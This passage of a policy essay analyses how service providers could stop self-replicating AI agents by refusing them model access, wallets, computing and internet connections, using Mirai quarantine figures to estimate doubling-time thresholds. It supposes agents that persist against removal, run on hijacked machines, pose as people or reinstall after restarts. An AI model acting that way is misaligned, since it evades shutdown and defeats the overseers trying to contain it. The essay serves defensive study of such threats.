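If agents depend on services, companies could stop them by refusing to provide those services. *Self-Sovereign Agent* states that a population of agents persists when it starts new copies faster than others take copies down. By refusing service, companies can make new copies harder to start and remove existing ones.

It works best against agents that use a company's model, since the company can cut off every copy it can identify. It may also work against some early commercial agents. *Self-Sovereign Agent* predicts that developers will want a share of the profits and so will at first favour one of two arrangements. In the first, all the copies pay their bills from one wallet shared with the developer, so anyone who can empty or freeze that wallet can stop them. In the second, each copy keeps its own wallet and passes only part of its surplus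 to the developer through a shared one, so freezing the shared wallet would cut off the developer's income but leave the copies running.

Companies have to recognise agents before they can refuse them service. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that current technical standards can show that an agent had permission to act but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a register that ties each agent to an identified person or firm, and argue that organisations should admit only registered agents. A register would make it easier for honest companies to refuse service, but it would not stop agents that pose as people, sellers that don't care who they serve, or the use of hijacked machines. It would also burden the many people who use agents for ordinary work, before anybody knew whether the danger was real.

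The internet connection is the service that matters for stopping replicators on hijacked machines. La Nouvelle Tribune reports figures that Anthropic cites on Mirai, a botnet that infected cameras and other household devices. When internet providers quarantined infected customers, 92% of the infections cleared within 14 days, compared with 74% among customers who were not notified. Most infections therefore cleared without intervention, probably because Mirai does not survive a restart. A replicator that reinstalled itself after a restart might be much harder to clear.

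If infections disappear at a steady rate, these figures imply that about 17% of those remaining disappear each day with quarantine, and about 9% without it. By the condition above, a replicator would have to double in less than about 3.8 days to keep growing under quarantine, while doubling in just over a week would be enough without it.

| Doubling time if nothing removed the copies | Without quarantine | With quarantine |
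|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Grows | Grows |
| 5 days | Grows | Shrinks |
| 10 days | Shrinks | Shrinks |

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to spread slowly, with a doubling time of "days". At that rate, quarantine could determine the outcome, though "days" could mean as few as two or three. The calculation assumes that every internet provider takes part in the quarantine. If half of them didn't, the population would keep growing among their customers and reinfecting the rest, as pines in one neglected valley can reseed a hillside that managers have cleared.

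The timing of a refusal matters as much as its coverage. Keeping fungi out of a region works only before they arrive, and at Craigieburn they were still in the soil after the pines had gone. Open weights are similar, because nobody can recall them once a developer has published them. Rented computing, bank accounts and internet connections are different, because their suppliers provide them continuously and can stop at any time. Refusing AI agents is therefore more promising for these services than for the models themselves.
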